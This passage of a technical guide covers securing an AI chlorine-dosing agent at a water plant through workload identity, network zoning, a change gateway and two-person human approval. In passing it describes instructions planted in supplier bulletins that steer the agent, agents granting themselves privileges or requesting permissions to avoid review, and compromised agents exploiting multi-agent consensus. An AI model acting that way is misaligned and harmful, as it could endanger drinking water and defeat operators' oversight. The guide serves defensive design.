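The agencies also recommend periodically comparing the registry with the agents that are running. The comparison may reveal an agent that a contractor installed without telling anyone. It may also reveal that the registry still lists an agent the plant retired last year, and an intruder could use that entry.

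Some agents can create sub-agents to handle parts of a task. A sub-agent that runs as a separate program would need its own entry before it could contact the gateway. If a sub-agent runs inside its parent's process, SPIRE cannot distinguish it from the parent, because SPIRE's checks identify processes. The simplest rule for a dosing agent is to forbid it from creating sub-agents.

The agencies say that agents must not change their own privileges, or delegate work without approval unless the delegation has an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants. In SPIRE, an engineer can mark a registration entry as administrative, which gives the program it identifies access to the server's management functions. An AI agent with that mark might be able to register new identities for itself. The plant should therefore reserve the mark for tools that people operate, and keep the credentials for editing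 the registry off the agent's host.

Mutual TLS is not enough to provide non-repudiation (preventing a sender from later denying that it sent a message), although the agencies expect it to. It authenticates the two ends of a connection but does not sign individual messages, so an investigator has to trust the gateway's log. The agencies separately recommend signing authorized commands, which would give the investigator evidence independent of the log.

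### Identity in a plant that cannot check it

The agent's identity does not reach the controller. Modbus, an industrial protocol from 1979 that is still widely used, has no field for a sender's identity. Newer variants of several industrial protocols authenticate the sender, but CISA and its partners report that owners often leave these features disabled to simplify integration or stay compatible with older equipment. Where a plant cannot use a secure variant, CISA and its partners recommend carrying the old protocol inside a protected connection between gateways, which handle authentication outside the controllers.

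In the water plant, the change gateway does this work and then sends the dosing PLC an ordinary Modbus command. The network between the gateway and the PLC has to rely on its zone boundary, because identity checks don't protect it. The gateway's credentials and software also become attractive targets, because whoever controls the gateway can write to the PLC under any name.

The plant also has to decide who issues the identities. Many companies run a single company-wide directory of users and computers, usually Microsoft's Active Directory. CISA and its partners advise against connecting IT and OT identity systems directly. If a plant uses Active Directory, they want it to be entirely separate, ideally with its own forest or domain. They cite Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to China, which has stolen Active Directory credentials from IT networks. If the same credentials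 work in the plant, an intruder can use them to move from the IT network into the plant's systems.

SPIRE servers in different organizations or departments can federate, so that each accepts identities issued by the other. Federation would be convenient if the dosing agent ran on the business network, but anyone who took over the office's SPIRE server could then issue a certificate in the agent's name. It is safer for the plant to run its own SPIRE server and issue the agent's identity from it, wherever the agent runs. The people who delegate to the agent would likewise sign in to the plant's identity service, not the company's.

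An isolated plant can verify a host's identity without a cloud provider, because SPIRE accepts a TPM, an existing certificate or a join token as proof. A join token is a secret that works once and expires after ten minutes by default. An engineer could generate one on the SPIRE server and enter it at the agent's host. Join tokens are reasonable for a plant with a few hosts, but they show only that somebody with the token set up the machine. A TPM ties the identity to a physical chip.

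The server's signing key needs the most protection, because a thief could use it to create any identity in the plant. By default, SPIRE replaces the signing key every 24 hours. The plant's computers also need accurate clocks, or they will reject valid certificates and accept expired ones.

### A draft for signed industrial commands

*ATTP for Industrial Control Systems* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for signed commands from agents to industrial equipment. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF. The 26 August 2026 version belongs to no IETF working group or other publication stream, and it expires on 27 February 2027 unless Sharif renews it. The "Standards Track" label on its first page shows the status Sharif intends for it, not IETF approval.

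Under the proposal, each agent carries a "passport", a signed file that lists its identity, owner, trust level, capabilities and public key. The agent signs every command and includes the time and a number it never reuses, so an attacker cannot record a command and send it again. A gateway verifies the passport and signature, and checks that the command is within the agent's capabilities and that the value is in a safe range. It then translates the command into Modbus for an unmodified controller. In Sharif's example, an agent lowers a boiler's setpoint from 850 to 780 degrees, and the gateway's checks take 1.87 milliseconds. He gives no measurements to support that figure.

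The example passport is valid for three months, so a thief who also took the private key could use the passport for about 46 days on average. Sharif relies on revocation to shorten that time. The plant's certificate authority broadcasts a signed notice, which is supposed to reach every gateway within one second. That would be much faster than waiting for a one-hour certificate to expire, provided somebody notices the theft.

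The draft still has inconsistencies. Sharif requires trust level 2 for writing a single Modbus value in one passage and level 3 in the boiler example. He requires level 4 for chlorine dosing, which means the agent's private key must be held in hardware. He also claims the scheme would have prevented the 2021 attack on a water plant in Oldsmar, Florida. By his account, an intruder reached an operator screen remotely and raised the dose of sodium hydroxide. Signatures would have stopped the command if the screen had no signing key. But operators need to send commands from that screen, so it would probably have had a key and signed the intruder's command too.

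### When the model runs somewhere else

The dosing agent has the same weakness as the operator screen. As with the planted bulletin, a valid identity shows which workload sent a request, but not whether the request is sound.

Attestation also covers only part of the agent workload. SPIRE checks the host and the process. If the plant packages the agent's instructions and tool list inside the container image, changing them changes the image's identifier, and the agent no longer qualifies for its certificate. If the program loads its instructions from a shared folder when it starts, anyone who can edit that folder can change the agent's behaviour without affecting its identity. Neither arrangement covers the documents the agent reads while it works.

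The largest gap appears when an outside provider hosts the model. The program on the plant's host only assembles the text, sends it to the provider and acts on the reply. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to prove that they are running expected and unmodified code. This program could pass that check every hour, even after the provider replaced the model, because its own code would not have changed. TLS confirms that the reply came from the provider's server, but not which model produced it. When the water plant's own staff change the model version, it counts as a privileged change and needs two approvals, but the provider could change it without anyone at the plant knowing.

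The plant can reduce this risk with a contract that requires the provider to keep a named version available and give notice before changing it. It can log the version that the provider reports with each reply, although this relies on the provider reporting it accurately. It can also send the model the same set of dosing problems every day and suspend the agent in the registry if the answers shift noticeably. Small changes to the model may be hard to spot because its answers vary somewhat even when it stays the same.

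A provider could in principle extend attestation to its own servers by having their hardware sign a record of the software and model they have loaded. Otherwise, the plant would have to run a model on its own computers, where it could compare the model file with the version it approved. The plant would then have to buy and maintain the hardware, and might have to accept a less capable model. These drawbacks may be acceptable for an agent that proposes changes to a single chlorine setpoint.

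## Dividing the plant network into zones and placing the agent

The layout of the water plant's network determines which machines the dosing agent can reach, wherever the plant runs the agent's model. This matters because the dosing PLC accepts any well-formed command and cannot check a certificate. In 2026, attackers hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that much of the affected equipment was exposed to the internet, had a default password or none, and was not separated from non-operational systems.

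### Grouping equipment and listing the necessary traffic

The International Society of Automation (ISA) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for securing industrial control systems. *Zero Trust Outcomes Using ISA/IEC 62443 Standards* (2024), a white paper from ISA's cybersecurity alliance, ISAGCA, describes how the standards divide a plant into zones and conduits. A conduit here includes the equipment that carries traffic between two zones, such as cables, switches and a firewall, and has its own security requirements.

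Engineers first group equipment by its function and the consequences of losing control of it. The standards limit how finely they can divide it by requiring that security measures not impair a plant's essential functions. These include automatic safety actions, process control, and the operator's ability to see and operate the equipment. If a firewall between the operator screen and the dosing PLC failed, operators could be unable to see the chlorine level, so the water plant keeps the screen and the PLC in one zone.

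The safety instrumented system needs its own zone. The US Department of War's *Zero Trust for Operational Technology* divides a generic drinking-water system into only three layers: business systems, plant servers and workstations, and process control. This division is a useful starting point, but its bottom layer contains both the controllers and the safety systems. If the plant built its network that way, an intruder who reached the PLC could attack the equipment that is supposed to stop the pump without crossing another boundary.

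The engineers then set a target security level for each zone. ISA/IEC 62443 defines four:

- Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse.
- Level 2 protects against deliberate attacks by people with general skills and simple tools.
- Level 3 protects against attackers who know control systems and have moderate resources.
- Level 4 protects against equally skilled attackers with extensive resources and strong motivation.

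A zone can have different targets for different kinds of requirement. The water plant might choose level 3 for the integrity of commands to the PLC but level 1 for the confidentiality of chlorine readings. A controller that uses ordinary Modbus cannot meet level 3 by itself, because it cannot authenticate a sender. The plant has to add protections around the controller to make up for this, or record the shortfall as a risk that management accepts.

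Next, the engineers list every data flow the plant needs, with its source, destination, protocol and purpose. The boundary devices allow those flows and deny everything else. Compiling the list is slow in an old plant, where people may not remember why two machines exchange data. Engineers can record traffic passively, but a recording from one quiet week would miss a monthly report or the changeover to a standby pump. If they then denied all unlisted traffic, the changeover might fail months later.

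### What the boundary devices do

A firewall compares each message on a conduit with a list of rules. A basic rule specifies a source, a destination and a port number, which usually indicates the kind of service. Some firewalls also decode industrial protocols, so they can allow a Modbus command that reads a value and block one that writes it.

A jump host is a hardened computer that remote users must pass through. An engineer signs in to it with multi-factor authentication and works on the plant from there, so the engineer's own laptop never connects to a controller. In its zero trust guide, CISA strongly recommends jump hosts because they add user authentication to networks whose devices have none. But an intruder who takes over the jump host gains all its access, so it needs patching more often than the controllers behind it.

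A secure gateway receives data from one zone, checks it, and passes it to another over a separate connection. The change gateway is a secure gateway that reads the agent's proposal and composes its own Modbus command, so the new setpoint is the only part of the proposal that reaches the PLC. The agent's written reasons go to the approvers.

A data diode is hardware that passes data one way. A typical design has a light source on the sending side and a light detector on the receiving side, with no fibre for a return signal, so no software error or stolen password can reverse the flow. But the receiver also cannot acknowledge a message or ask for a missing one. The sending software usually numbers its messages so that the receiver can detect a gap, and may send them more than once. A diode does not check whether the readings it passes are true.

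### Three places to run the agent

The dosing agent could run outside the plant, inside the control zone, or in an intermediate zone between the business network and the controllers. Engineers often call the intermediate zone an industrial demilitarized zone (DMZ).

| | Outside provider or business network | Intermediate zone | Control zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | Exported copies; plant data may leave the company | Recent copies, chosen by the plant | Live values from every device |
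| Delay | Seconds, sometimes longer | Seconds | Seconds for the model, almost none for the network |
| Dependence on outside links | Agent stops when the link fails | None if the plant hosts the model | None if the plant hosts the model |
| Damage if the agent fails | Bad proposals and leaked data | Bad proposals, which still have to pass the gateway | Direct commands to the PLC |

The control zone offers the freshest data and the shortest delay. This helps a small predictive model that adjusts a motor many times a second, but it matters little for an agent that makes a proposal every hour and then waits for a person to approve it, especially as treated water spends about four hours in the tank. Placing the agent there would save a few seconds but put a program that reads outside documents on the same network as a PLC that accepts any command.

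For a dosing agent, the intermediate zone is the best of the three. Running the agent in the business network is cheaper, and companies already run most of their language models there, but the plant would have to accept proposals from the part of the company most exposed to email and the web. The plant would also lose the agent whenever it disconnected that network during an attack.

The plant can run the agent's program in the industrial DMZ and still use an outside provider's model. ISAGCA recommends that control equipment never connect directly to a cloud service, and that a separate component in the DMZ handle the connection. The agent's host would connect through a proxy that allows only the provider's address, but the proxy would have difficulty recognizing a network diagram in the text the agent sends. CISA and its partners' guide to AI in OT lists network diagrams among the engineering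 data most valuable to attackers, so the plant should keep such documents where the agent cannot read them.

### Data out one way, proposals in through the gateway

Where plant data crosses into a business network, CISA and its partners recommend one-way transfer and a staging area that staff can audit. The water plant can apply this by dividing its network into six zones. The target levels are illustrative, and the design assumes the plant hosts the model.

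| Zone | Contents | Result of a takeover | Target level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | Office computers, email, maintenance planning | Stolen records, planted documents | Set by the company's IT policy |
| Exchange | Copies of readings, maintenance log, supplier bulletins | False information for the agent | 2 |
| Agent | Dosing agent, its tools and its model | Bad proposals | 2 |
| Gateway | Change gateway, identity services, approval terminals | Unapproved changes to the setpoint | 3 |
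| Control | PLC, operator screens, SCADA, historian | Unsafe water | 3 |
| Safety | Safety instrumented system | No automatic stop in an emergency | 3 |

The historian sends its readings through a data diode to a copy in the exchange zone. The agent queries this copy, reads the maintenance log beside it, and sends any proposal to the change gateway with credentials from the plant's identity services. The gateway runs its usual checks, and staff approve or reject the proposal at terminals in the gateway's zone. If they approve it, the gateway writes the new setpoint, and the resulting chlorine readings reach the agent through the diode.

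The gateway has its own zone for two reasons. If it were in the agent's zone, any other program there could attack it without crossing a boundary. If it were in the control zone, an intruder who exploited a flaw in its software could reach every controller. With a firewall between the gateway and the control zone, the intruder could reach only the dosing PLC.

Using the gateway to supply the agent's data as well would save the cost of a diode, but every historian query would then pass through the one machine in the design that can forward a write from outside the control zone. This would give an intruder more opportunities to find a flaw in that machine. A small plant that cannot afford a diode could use a firewall that lets the historian open connections outwards and blocks all connections inwards. This is weaker than a diode because replies still come back over each connection, and a malicious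 reply might exploit a flaw in the historian's software.

If a one-way data feed fails, the agent can end up relying on old readings. Suppose the feed fails at 11:00 and a storm muddies the reservoir at noon. At 14:00 the agent might propose a dose based on readings three hours old. The plant can require each proposal to include the time and value of the agent's latest chlorine reading. The gateway would refuse the proposal if that reading was more than 15 minutes old or differed noticeably from the value the gateway had just read from the PLC.

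The gateway controls only commands that come from outside the control zone. An operator at the screen, or an engineer with a laptop plugged into a control-zone switch, can still write to the PLC directly. The plant needs that ability in an emergency and has to protect it with locked rooms and its own procedures.

### Checking the thirty paths

Each of the six zones could open connections to the other five, which makes 30 possible paths. The table shows the seven that the design permits. Each row is the zone that opens the connection, and a dash means the boundary devices deny it.

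| From / to | Business | Exchange | Agent | Gateway | Control | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | | Documents, data requests | – | – | – | – |
| Exchange | – | | – | – | – | – |
| Agent | – | Data requests | | Proposals, identity requests | – | – |
| Gateway | Logs, through a diode | – | – | | Setpoint reads and writes | – |
| Control | – | Readings, through a diode | – | – | | – |
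| Safety | – | – | – | – | Status, through a diode | |

No zone can open a connection to the safety system, which stops the pump through its own wiring. An engineer installs certificates by hand on the servers in the exchange zone, because automatic renewal would require an eighth path, from that zone to the identity services.

As well as checking each cell, the engineers have to follow chains of permitted paths, because an intruder can take over a machine in one zone and use it to enter the next. One chain leads from the agent's zone through the gateway to the PLC, as intended. Chains from the business network go no further than the exchange zone.

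The business network cannot open a connection to the agent, the gateway or the controllers, but text from it can still reach the agent. Somebody in the business network could plant an instruction in a supplier's bulletin, which the agent then requests from the exchange zone. The instruction may influence the agent, which can send a proposal to the gateway, which can write to the PLC. A firewall cannot block this route without cutting off the documents the agent needs, so the plant has to rely on the gateway's limits and the people who approve the change.

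A simple check is to delete the gateway's row and column and look for any remaining chain into the control zone, counting replies as well as connections. In this design, only the safety system's status messages remain, so neither the agent nor the business network can affect the PLC except through the gateway.

Suppose an engineer installs a jump host in the exchange zone so that a pump supplier can maintain the PLC remotely. This adds a path from the exchange zone to the control zone. The new path and the agent's path to the historian copy are each there for a good reason, but together they form a route from the agent through the exchange zone to the PLC that bypasses the gateway. An intruder would still need to break into the historian copy and then the jump host, but no zone boundary separates those two machines.

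The plant can avoid this route by putting the jump host in a seventh zone that neither the agent nor the exchange zone can reach. A supplier could still use the jump host to bypass the gateway, so the control room should open the path only for a booked maintenance session. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Walid Dimachkie of Appgate, a company that sells access-control software, recommends assuming that a contractor's device is compromised. He advises operators to watch and record each session, hide the passwords from the contractor, and be able to end the session immediately.

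### Smaller divisions inside the zones

A path between two zones may still allow too much access. The dosing PLC might hold 200 values, of which the gateway needs to read three and write one. Microsegmentation sets narrower rules for particular devices, users or data. CISA's examples include read and write permission for individual data points in a controller. In the water plant, a firewall that decodes Modbus could allow the gateway to write only the chlorine setpoint. An intruder who took over the gateway could still request a dangerous dose, but could not change an alarm limit or start another pump. The PLC's program should therefore also cap the setpoint, independently of the gateway.

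The agents also need to be separated from one another. The water plant's maintenance and reporting agents have no reason to propose a chlorine dose. The reporting agent may also read the widest range of outside documents, which gives an attacker more places to insert malicious instructions. If it shared a host with the dosing agent and could run code, those instructions could lead it to tamper with the dosing agent's files. The plant can put each agent in its own small zone, called an enclave, and block all traffic between the enclaves. Only the dosing agent's enclave would have a path to the gateway.

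Dividing the agent zone into three would increase the number of zones from six to eight and the number of possible paths from 30 to 56. Each extra boundary needs rules that somebody has to maintain, so the plant should add one only where it blocks something harmful.

An intruder who controls the agent's host can delete or rewrite any log stored there, so the plant should rely on logs made by other machines. The historian copy logs the agent's queries, and the gateway logs the agent's proposals. CISA advises operators to send recordings of privileged sessions out of the OT network without allowing control in the other direction. In the water plant, the gateway sends its log through a diode to the company's security staff. It also keeps its own copy, because an intruder in the business network could delete the security staff's copy.

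The agent must also be unable to edit the firewall rules that confine it. A firewall program on the agent's own host is a poor boundary, since an intruder with administrator rights there could switch it off. The rules belong on separate equipment whose settings page cannot be reached from the agent's zone. Engineers should also check the agent's tools, because a general "network troubleshooting" tool might include permission to change a firewall without the person who added it having noticed.

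### How plants lose the separation

CISA's zero trust guide calls segmentation one of the most effective controls in OT but warns that "segmentation alone is not foolproof". The weaknesses it mentions include bridged air gaps, loose rules and errors in virtual local area networks (VLANs). VLANs use software settings to divide the machines on shared switches into separate networks, so one wrong setting can put an office computer and a PLC on the same VLAN. CISA wants operators to treat segmentation as a policy they continually enforce and check, because a network that was well divided at first may not stay that way.

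Sharing administrator accounts between zones weakens the boundary between them, even if the firewall rules stay the same. An intruder who steals a shared account's password in the office can use the permitted path into the exchange zone and sign in to the historian copy.

A single management network can undo the restrictions in the table. If one server handles backups and updates for all six zones, and every machine can exchange data with it, any zone can reach any other through that server, and all 30 paths exist again. CISA suggests that operators may need to manage segmentation over a network separate from the one that carries operational traffic. That separation helps, but an intruder can still cross between zones if the management network connects them. The water plant could manage the control and safety zones from separate workstations inside them, and block machines in the other zones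 from opening connections to the management server.

Permissive rules often begin as temporary repairs. An engineer trying to restore a data feed may allow all traffic from the exchange zone to the control zone and forget to remove the rule. The plant can give every temporary rule an expiry time and have two people approve any extension. CISA notes that excessive traffic into the OT network can indicate poor segmentation, so counting inbound connections might reveal a forgotten rule.

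Agents' tools create a newer problem. A tool server is a program that carries out an agent's requests, such as looking up a chlorine reading. Suppose a developer wants fresher data than the historian copy provides and connects the tool server to both the agent's zone and the control zone. Even if the agent's tool only reads values, the server can send any Modbus command, and its traffic to the control zone never crosses the firewall. An intruder who took over the server could write straight to the PLC. Engineers would not find this route in the firewall rules, so they would have to check every machine for a second network connection.

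Equipment suppliers can create routes too. Some OT devices now include AI features that need an internet connection, and CISA and its partners warn that owners may not know about external connections if suppliers do not disclose them. Contractors may also connect their tools temporarily. FedScoop's *How agencies can secure OT without shutting it down*, an opinion piece, says that many organizations still rely on outdated network diagrams. If an engineer filled in the reachability table from such a diagram, the table would not match the current network.

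A plant kept entirely offline still needs protection. The Department of War argues that isolation can create a false sense of security, because insiders, temporary connections and storage devices can still bring an attack inside. CISA recommends encrypting data on removable media, verifying its digital signatures and restricting who may use it. A plant that brings model updates to its agent on a USB drive needs these precautions as much as one that downloads the updates.

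### Adapting office methods to a plant

Office IT departments have mature tools for dividing networks, but CISA gives several reasons not to copy their methods unchanged. Offices often group computers by department or application, mainly to contain breaches and manage access. Plants have to group equipment by its role in the physical process, and they design each zone to keep its critical functions running if it loses the others. Office traffic also flows more freely in both directions, whereas OT systems mostly send data out and accept few incoming connections.

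The response to an intrusion also differs. Because suddenly isolating plant equipment can cause a safety incident, CISA wants security staff and operators to decide in advance which functions can continue in isolation and for how long. If the water plant's security software cut off the gateway, dosing could continue at the current setpoint, but if it cut the PLC off from the operator screen, staff might have to send somebody to the pump.

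The US National Security Agency (NSA) published its own advice on 8 October 2026 in an information sheet, *Hardening Department of War Critical Operational Technology Environments with Zero Trust Principles*. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* reports that the sheet is mainly for the owners and operators of national security systems, Department of War networks and defence contractors' networks, though the agency says it also applies to people who protect other critical infrastructure. One of its aims is to limit lateral movement, in which an intruder moves from one machine to the next, as in the chains through the water plant's zones. ExecutiveGov reports that the NSA also sees the growing use of AI in OT as a source of new attack surfaces. The NSA's announcement set no deadline for adopting the advice.

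New boundaries can interrupt a plant if engineers have missed a necessary data flow. Justin Chin of Ping Identity, which sells identity software, said at the event MeriTalk covered that operators should first run gateways in a monitoring-only mode and then tighten the rules gradually. A gateway in that mode blocks nothing, so it would be a poor way to introduce a new agent that could already write to the PLC. The water plant could instead keep the gateway's write function off for the first few months, while the gateway records which proposals it would have passed and operators enter any changes themselves.

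## Running a two-person approval

Once the water plant turns on the gateway's write function, the two approvers are the last people who can stop a bad proposal before it changes the dose. The protection they give depends on who may approve, what they look at, and whether the PLC receives the command they signed.

### From launch switches to setpoints

The US military's two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon. Each member of the pair must know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong. In a missile launch centre, two officers turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Banks have a similar rule called dual control, in which two employees each hold one key to the vault, or half of its combination. For a large transfer, one employee enters the payment and another releases it.

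The rule also appears in catalogues of computer security measures, such as *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Entry AC-3(2) calls for dual authorization of privileged commands that each organization specifies. Entry CM-5(4) calls for two qualified people to approve and implement changes to a system's components and operating procedures. Both people are accountable for the change and need enough expertise to judge whether it correctly implements what the organization approved. The August 2025 update lists no changes to either entry.

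NIST treats separation of duties as a different control, AC-5, which divides jobs among people so that, for example, the staff who manage access do not also manage the audit records. The water plant needs both controls. An engineer who could edit both the list of approvers and the gateway's log could invent two approvers, sign a change in their names and delete the evidence.

ISA/IEC 62443 comes closest to the dosing case. Its part on components, ISA (2018), requires equipment to support dual approval for actions that could seriously affect an industrial process, and gives changing a critical setpoint as an example. The requirement applies only at security level 4. The water plant chose level 3 for its gateway and control zones, so its two-person rule exceeds what its target level requires. Under the standard, dual approval should also not delay an emergency shutdown.

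### One change, from request to result

Suppose a storm muddies the reservoir, and at 15:00 the dosing agent, acting for Dana, the shift operator, proposes 2.6 milligrams of chlorine per litre. The engineered band ends at 2.2, so the gateway opens a two-person request and writes a change record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request number | 4417, never reused |
| Target | Chlorine setpoint on the dosing PLC |
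| Present value | 1.8 mg/L |
| New value | 2.6 mg/L |
| Requested by | Dosing agent, acting for Dana |
| Valid until | 15:30 |
| Rollback | Restore 1.8 and alert the control room |

Without an exact record, two people might agree to "raise chlorine for the storm", and the agent could then send 6.2.

The gateway then computes a hash of the record, a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint. Changing one digit of the record changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256. Without the hash, someone with access to the stored request could change 2.6 to 6.2 after the approvers had agreed to it.

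The gateway then sends the request to Omar, the shift supervisor, and Ruth, a water-quality engineer, neither of whom had any part in making it. Dana may approve routine moves inside the band, but the gateway excludes her here because her instructions can influence what the agent proposes. If she could also approve, a mistaken idea of hers would need only one other person's approval.

Besides the agent's explanation, Omar's and Ruth's terminals show the setpoint, the chlorine reading and the flow, which the gateway reads from the PLC. The gateway also calculates the effect of the change. At a flow of 500 cubic metres an hour, the extra 0.8 milligrams per litre comes to 400 grams of chlorine an hour, and the first of that water would leave the storage tank at about 19:00. Omar checks the muddiness of the incoming water on the operator screen, and Ruth tests a sample by hand. If they had read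 only the agent's summary, a fouled sensor could have misled the agent and both approvers in the same way.

Omar and Ruth each sign the hash with a private key on a personal smart card. If they shared a card or an account, one person could approve twice. They also use separate terminals, because an intruder who controlled a terminal could display 2.0 while the card signed the hash of a record for 2.6. With separate terminals, the intruder would have to take over both.

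Either approver can end the request by rejecting it. The agent might propose the same dose again an hour later, perhaps to a new shift, and eventually find two people who agree. The gateway should therefore show approvers any recent rejection of a similar change and the reason for it.

If both approve, the gateway checks the signatures and recomputes the hash from the record it is about to carry out. It also confirms that the request has not expired and that the setpoint is still 1.8. If an operator had raised the dose to 2.4 by hand, Omar and Ruth would have approved a change from a setpoint that was no longer current. Without the expiry time, an approval given during the storm could take effect the next morning, after the water had cleared.

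An approval also works only once. The gateway marks request 4417 as used before it sends the Modbus command. Otherwise, someone could replay the signed request after the operators had returned the dose to 1.8. If the gateway crashes after marking the request but before receiving the PLC's reply, the command may or may not have reached the PLC. When it restarts, the gateway should read the setpoint and alert the control room instead of resending the command.

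The gateway builds the command from the signed record and ignores any later message from the agent. Otherwise, the agent could send the pump a different command from the one that was approved. The gateway then reads the setpoint back, and after 30 minutes it checks whether the measured chlorine has risen as expected. Without that check, a jammed pump could leave the water underdosed while the log showed a successful change.

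The log holds the record, both signatures, the readings shown on the approvers' terminals, and the result. Security staff can verify the signatures with the approvers' public keys, so they don't have to rely on the gateway to identify who approved the change. They can also compare the log with the historian's setpoint data. A setpoint change that has neither two valid signatures nor an operator's entry explaining it suggests that somebody took over or bypassed the gateway.

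### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a bad change with probability *p*. If their misses are unrelated, both miss it with probability *p*². At *p* = 0.1, one reviewer lets through 10% of bad changes and two let through 1%.

Reviewers' misses are rarely unrelated, because colleagues share training, instruments and assumptions. The correlation *r* measures how closely their misses go together, from 0 for unrelated misses to 1 for reviewers who always miss the same changes. To include it, count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. Each reviewer's result then has an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which makes the covariance between them *r* · *p*(1 − *p*). The probability that both miss is the product of the averages plus the covariance:

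P(both miss) = *p*² + *r* · *p*(1 − *p*)

| Correlation *r* | Both miss, if *p* = 0.1 | Both miss, if *p* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 11.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 15.3% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 30.0% |

If two reviewers each miss 10% of bad changes, a correlation of 0.3 between their misses makes a joint miss almost four times as likely as it would be if they were independent. Dividing the formula by *p* gives the chance that Ruth misses a bad change that Omar missed, which is *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.3, that is 37%. Ruth would catch 63% of Omar's misses, although she catches 90% of bad changes overall.

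Reviewers' mistakes can be correlated even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose 90% of bad changes are fairly obvious, and each reviewer misses 5% of them. The other 10% are deceptive, and each reviewer misses 55% of those. Each reviewer misses 10% of bad changes overall, but 3.25% are missed by both, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25.

An attacker would choose deceptive changes, and both reviewers miss about 30% of those, even if their judgements are otherwise independent. A plant that tested its approvers only with obvious mistakes, such as a tripled dose, would overestimate how well they protect it against a deliberate attack.

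### Agents as reviewers

The water plant accepts approvals only from people, although the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would let several agents approve actions with moderate stakes. The agencies also suggest that a secondary agent check each new task against policy before another agent carries it out.

An agent reviewer doesn't get tired and could compare every proposal with years of records. But two agents that run on the same model will probably share its mistakes. If each agent misses 10% of bad changes and their misses have a correlation of 0.9, adding a second agent would reduce the share that gets through only from 10% to 9.1%. Giving the reviewing agent different instructions may help, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

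Choosing another company's model may not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, evaluated more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that shared a developer or a design tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. These tests did not involve industrial approvals, so they cannot provide a value of *r* for the water plant, but they make it unreasonable to assume that *r* is zero.

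Agents can also pass mistakes on to one another. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a failure in which one agent invents an output and other agents accept it as true. They also warn that a compromised agent may exploit the consensus mechanism. Their advice on agent approval would be stronger if it required the approving agents to use different models or sources of information.

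The water plant could still use a second agent as a reviewer if its only power were to object. The reviewer would see the change record and plant readings, but not the supplier's bulletins or the dosing agent's written reasons, so text planted in those documents could not reach it. Its objection would appear on the approvers' terminals only after both had recorded a decision, and they could then reconsider. A lack of objection would not count in favor of the change. The plant would need to watch for false alarms, because approvers would soon ignore a reviewer that objected to every fifth proposal.

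### Whether an agent may open the request

The plant also has to decide whether an agent may start a two-person request. Dunbar's *Trust, but verify* describes a storage company's product that requires independent approval for sensitive operations, whether a person or an AI agent requests them. The piece is marketing and reports no test results. A stricter design would let the agent advise but require a person to write the request.

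The stricter design makes somebody think about the change before the approvers see it, and it prevents a malfunctioning agent from flooding them with requests. But Dana might copy 2.6 from the agent's advice into the form with little extra thought. The log would then name her as the requester, and the plant would lose the cryptographic evidence of where the proposal came from. An investigator might not learn that the figure came from an agent.

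It seems better to let the agent open requests for setpoint changes under its own name, with a limit on how often it may do so. The water plant already forbids the agent to change its own model, instructions, tools or permissions. It should also forbid the agent to request these changes, because a misbehaving agent could ask for a permission that would let it avoid review. A person would have to write the request and explain why the plant needs the change.

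In their advice on operating agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend quarantining any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They also recommend regularly testing whether an agent can get around its human reviewers, and giving priority to incidents in which a reviewer refused an action. They suggest lowering an agent's trust level when it behaves abnormally. For instance, after two rejections in a week, the water plant could suspend the dosing agent's ability to open two-person requests until an engineer had found out why it made the rejected proposals.

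### What hospitals have learned from double-checking

Hospitals have long had a second person check for the first person's mistakes. Many require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before one of them gives it to a patient. This is similar to approving a chlorine dose, because in both cases someone compares a proposed quantity with the records, and an error may be irreversible.

The evidence that double-checking works is weak. A 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to say that it leads to fewer errors than single-checking, according to the summary in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*. Most of the comparative studies did not define or measure how closely nurses followed the procedure for independent checks. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* later cited the review as showing that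 double-checking is not effective. That claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because studies that did not establish whether nurses checked independently can't show that independent checking fails.

The older comparisons are small or show modest effects. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital in Victoria that let one nurse check medicines that had previously required two. Staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. With so few reports, the comparison could have missed a large difference in either direction. It also counted only errors that somebody noticed and reported.

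*Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites another study, which found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines with single-checking and 2.12 with double-checking. The researchers doubted that this 29% reduction mattered clinically. If the whole difference came from the second nurse, that nurse missed about 71% of the errors that a single check would have let through. With *p* = 0.1, the formula above then gives a correlation of about 0.68. The true miss rate is unknown, so the calculation only illustrates how far a real double-check can fall short of the 90% reduction expected if the two checks were independent.

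*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) has better data. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital and recorded how they checked each one. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked the doses then compared them with the patients' records to find errors.

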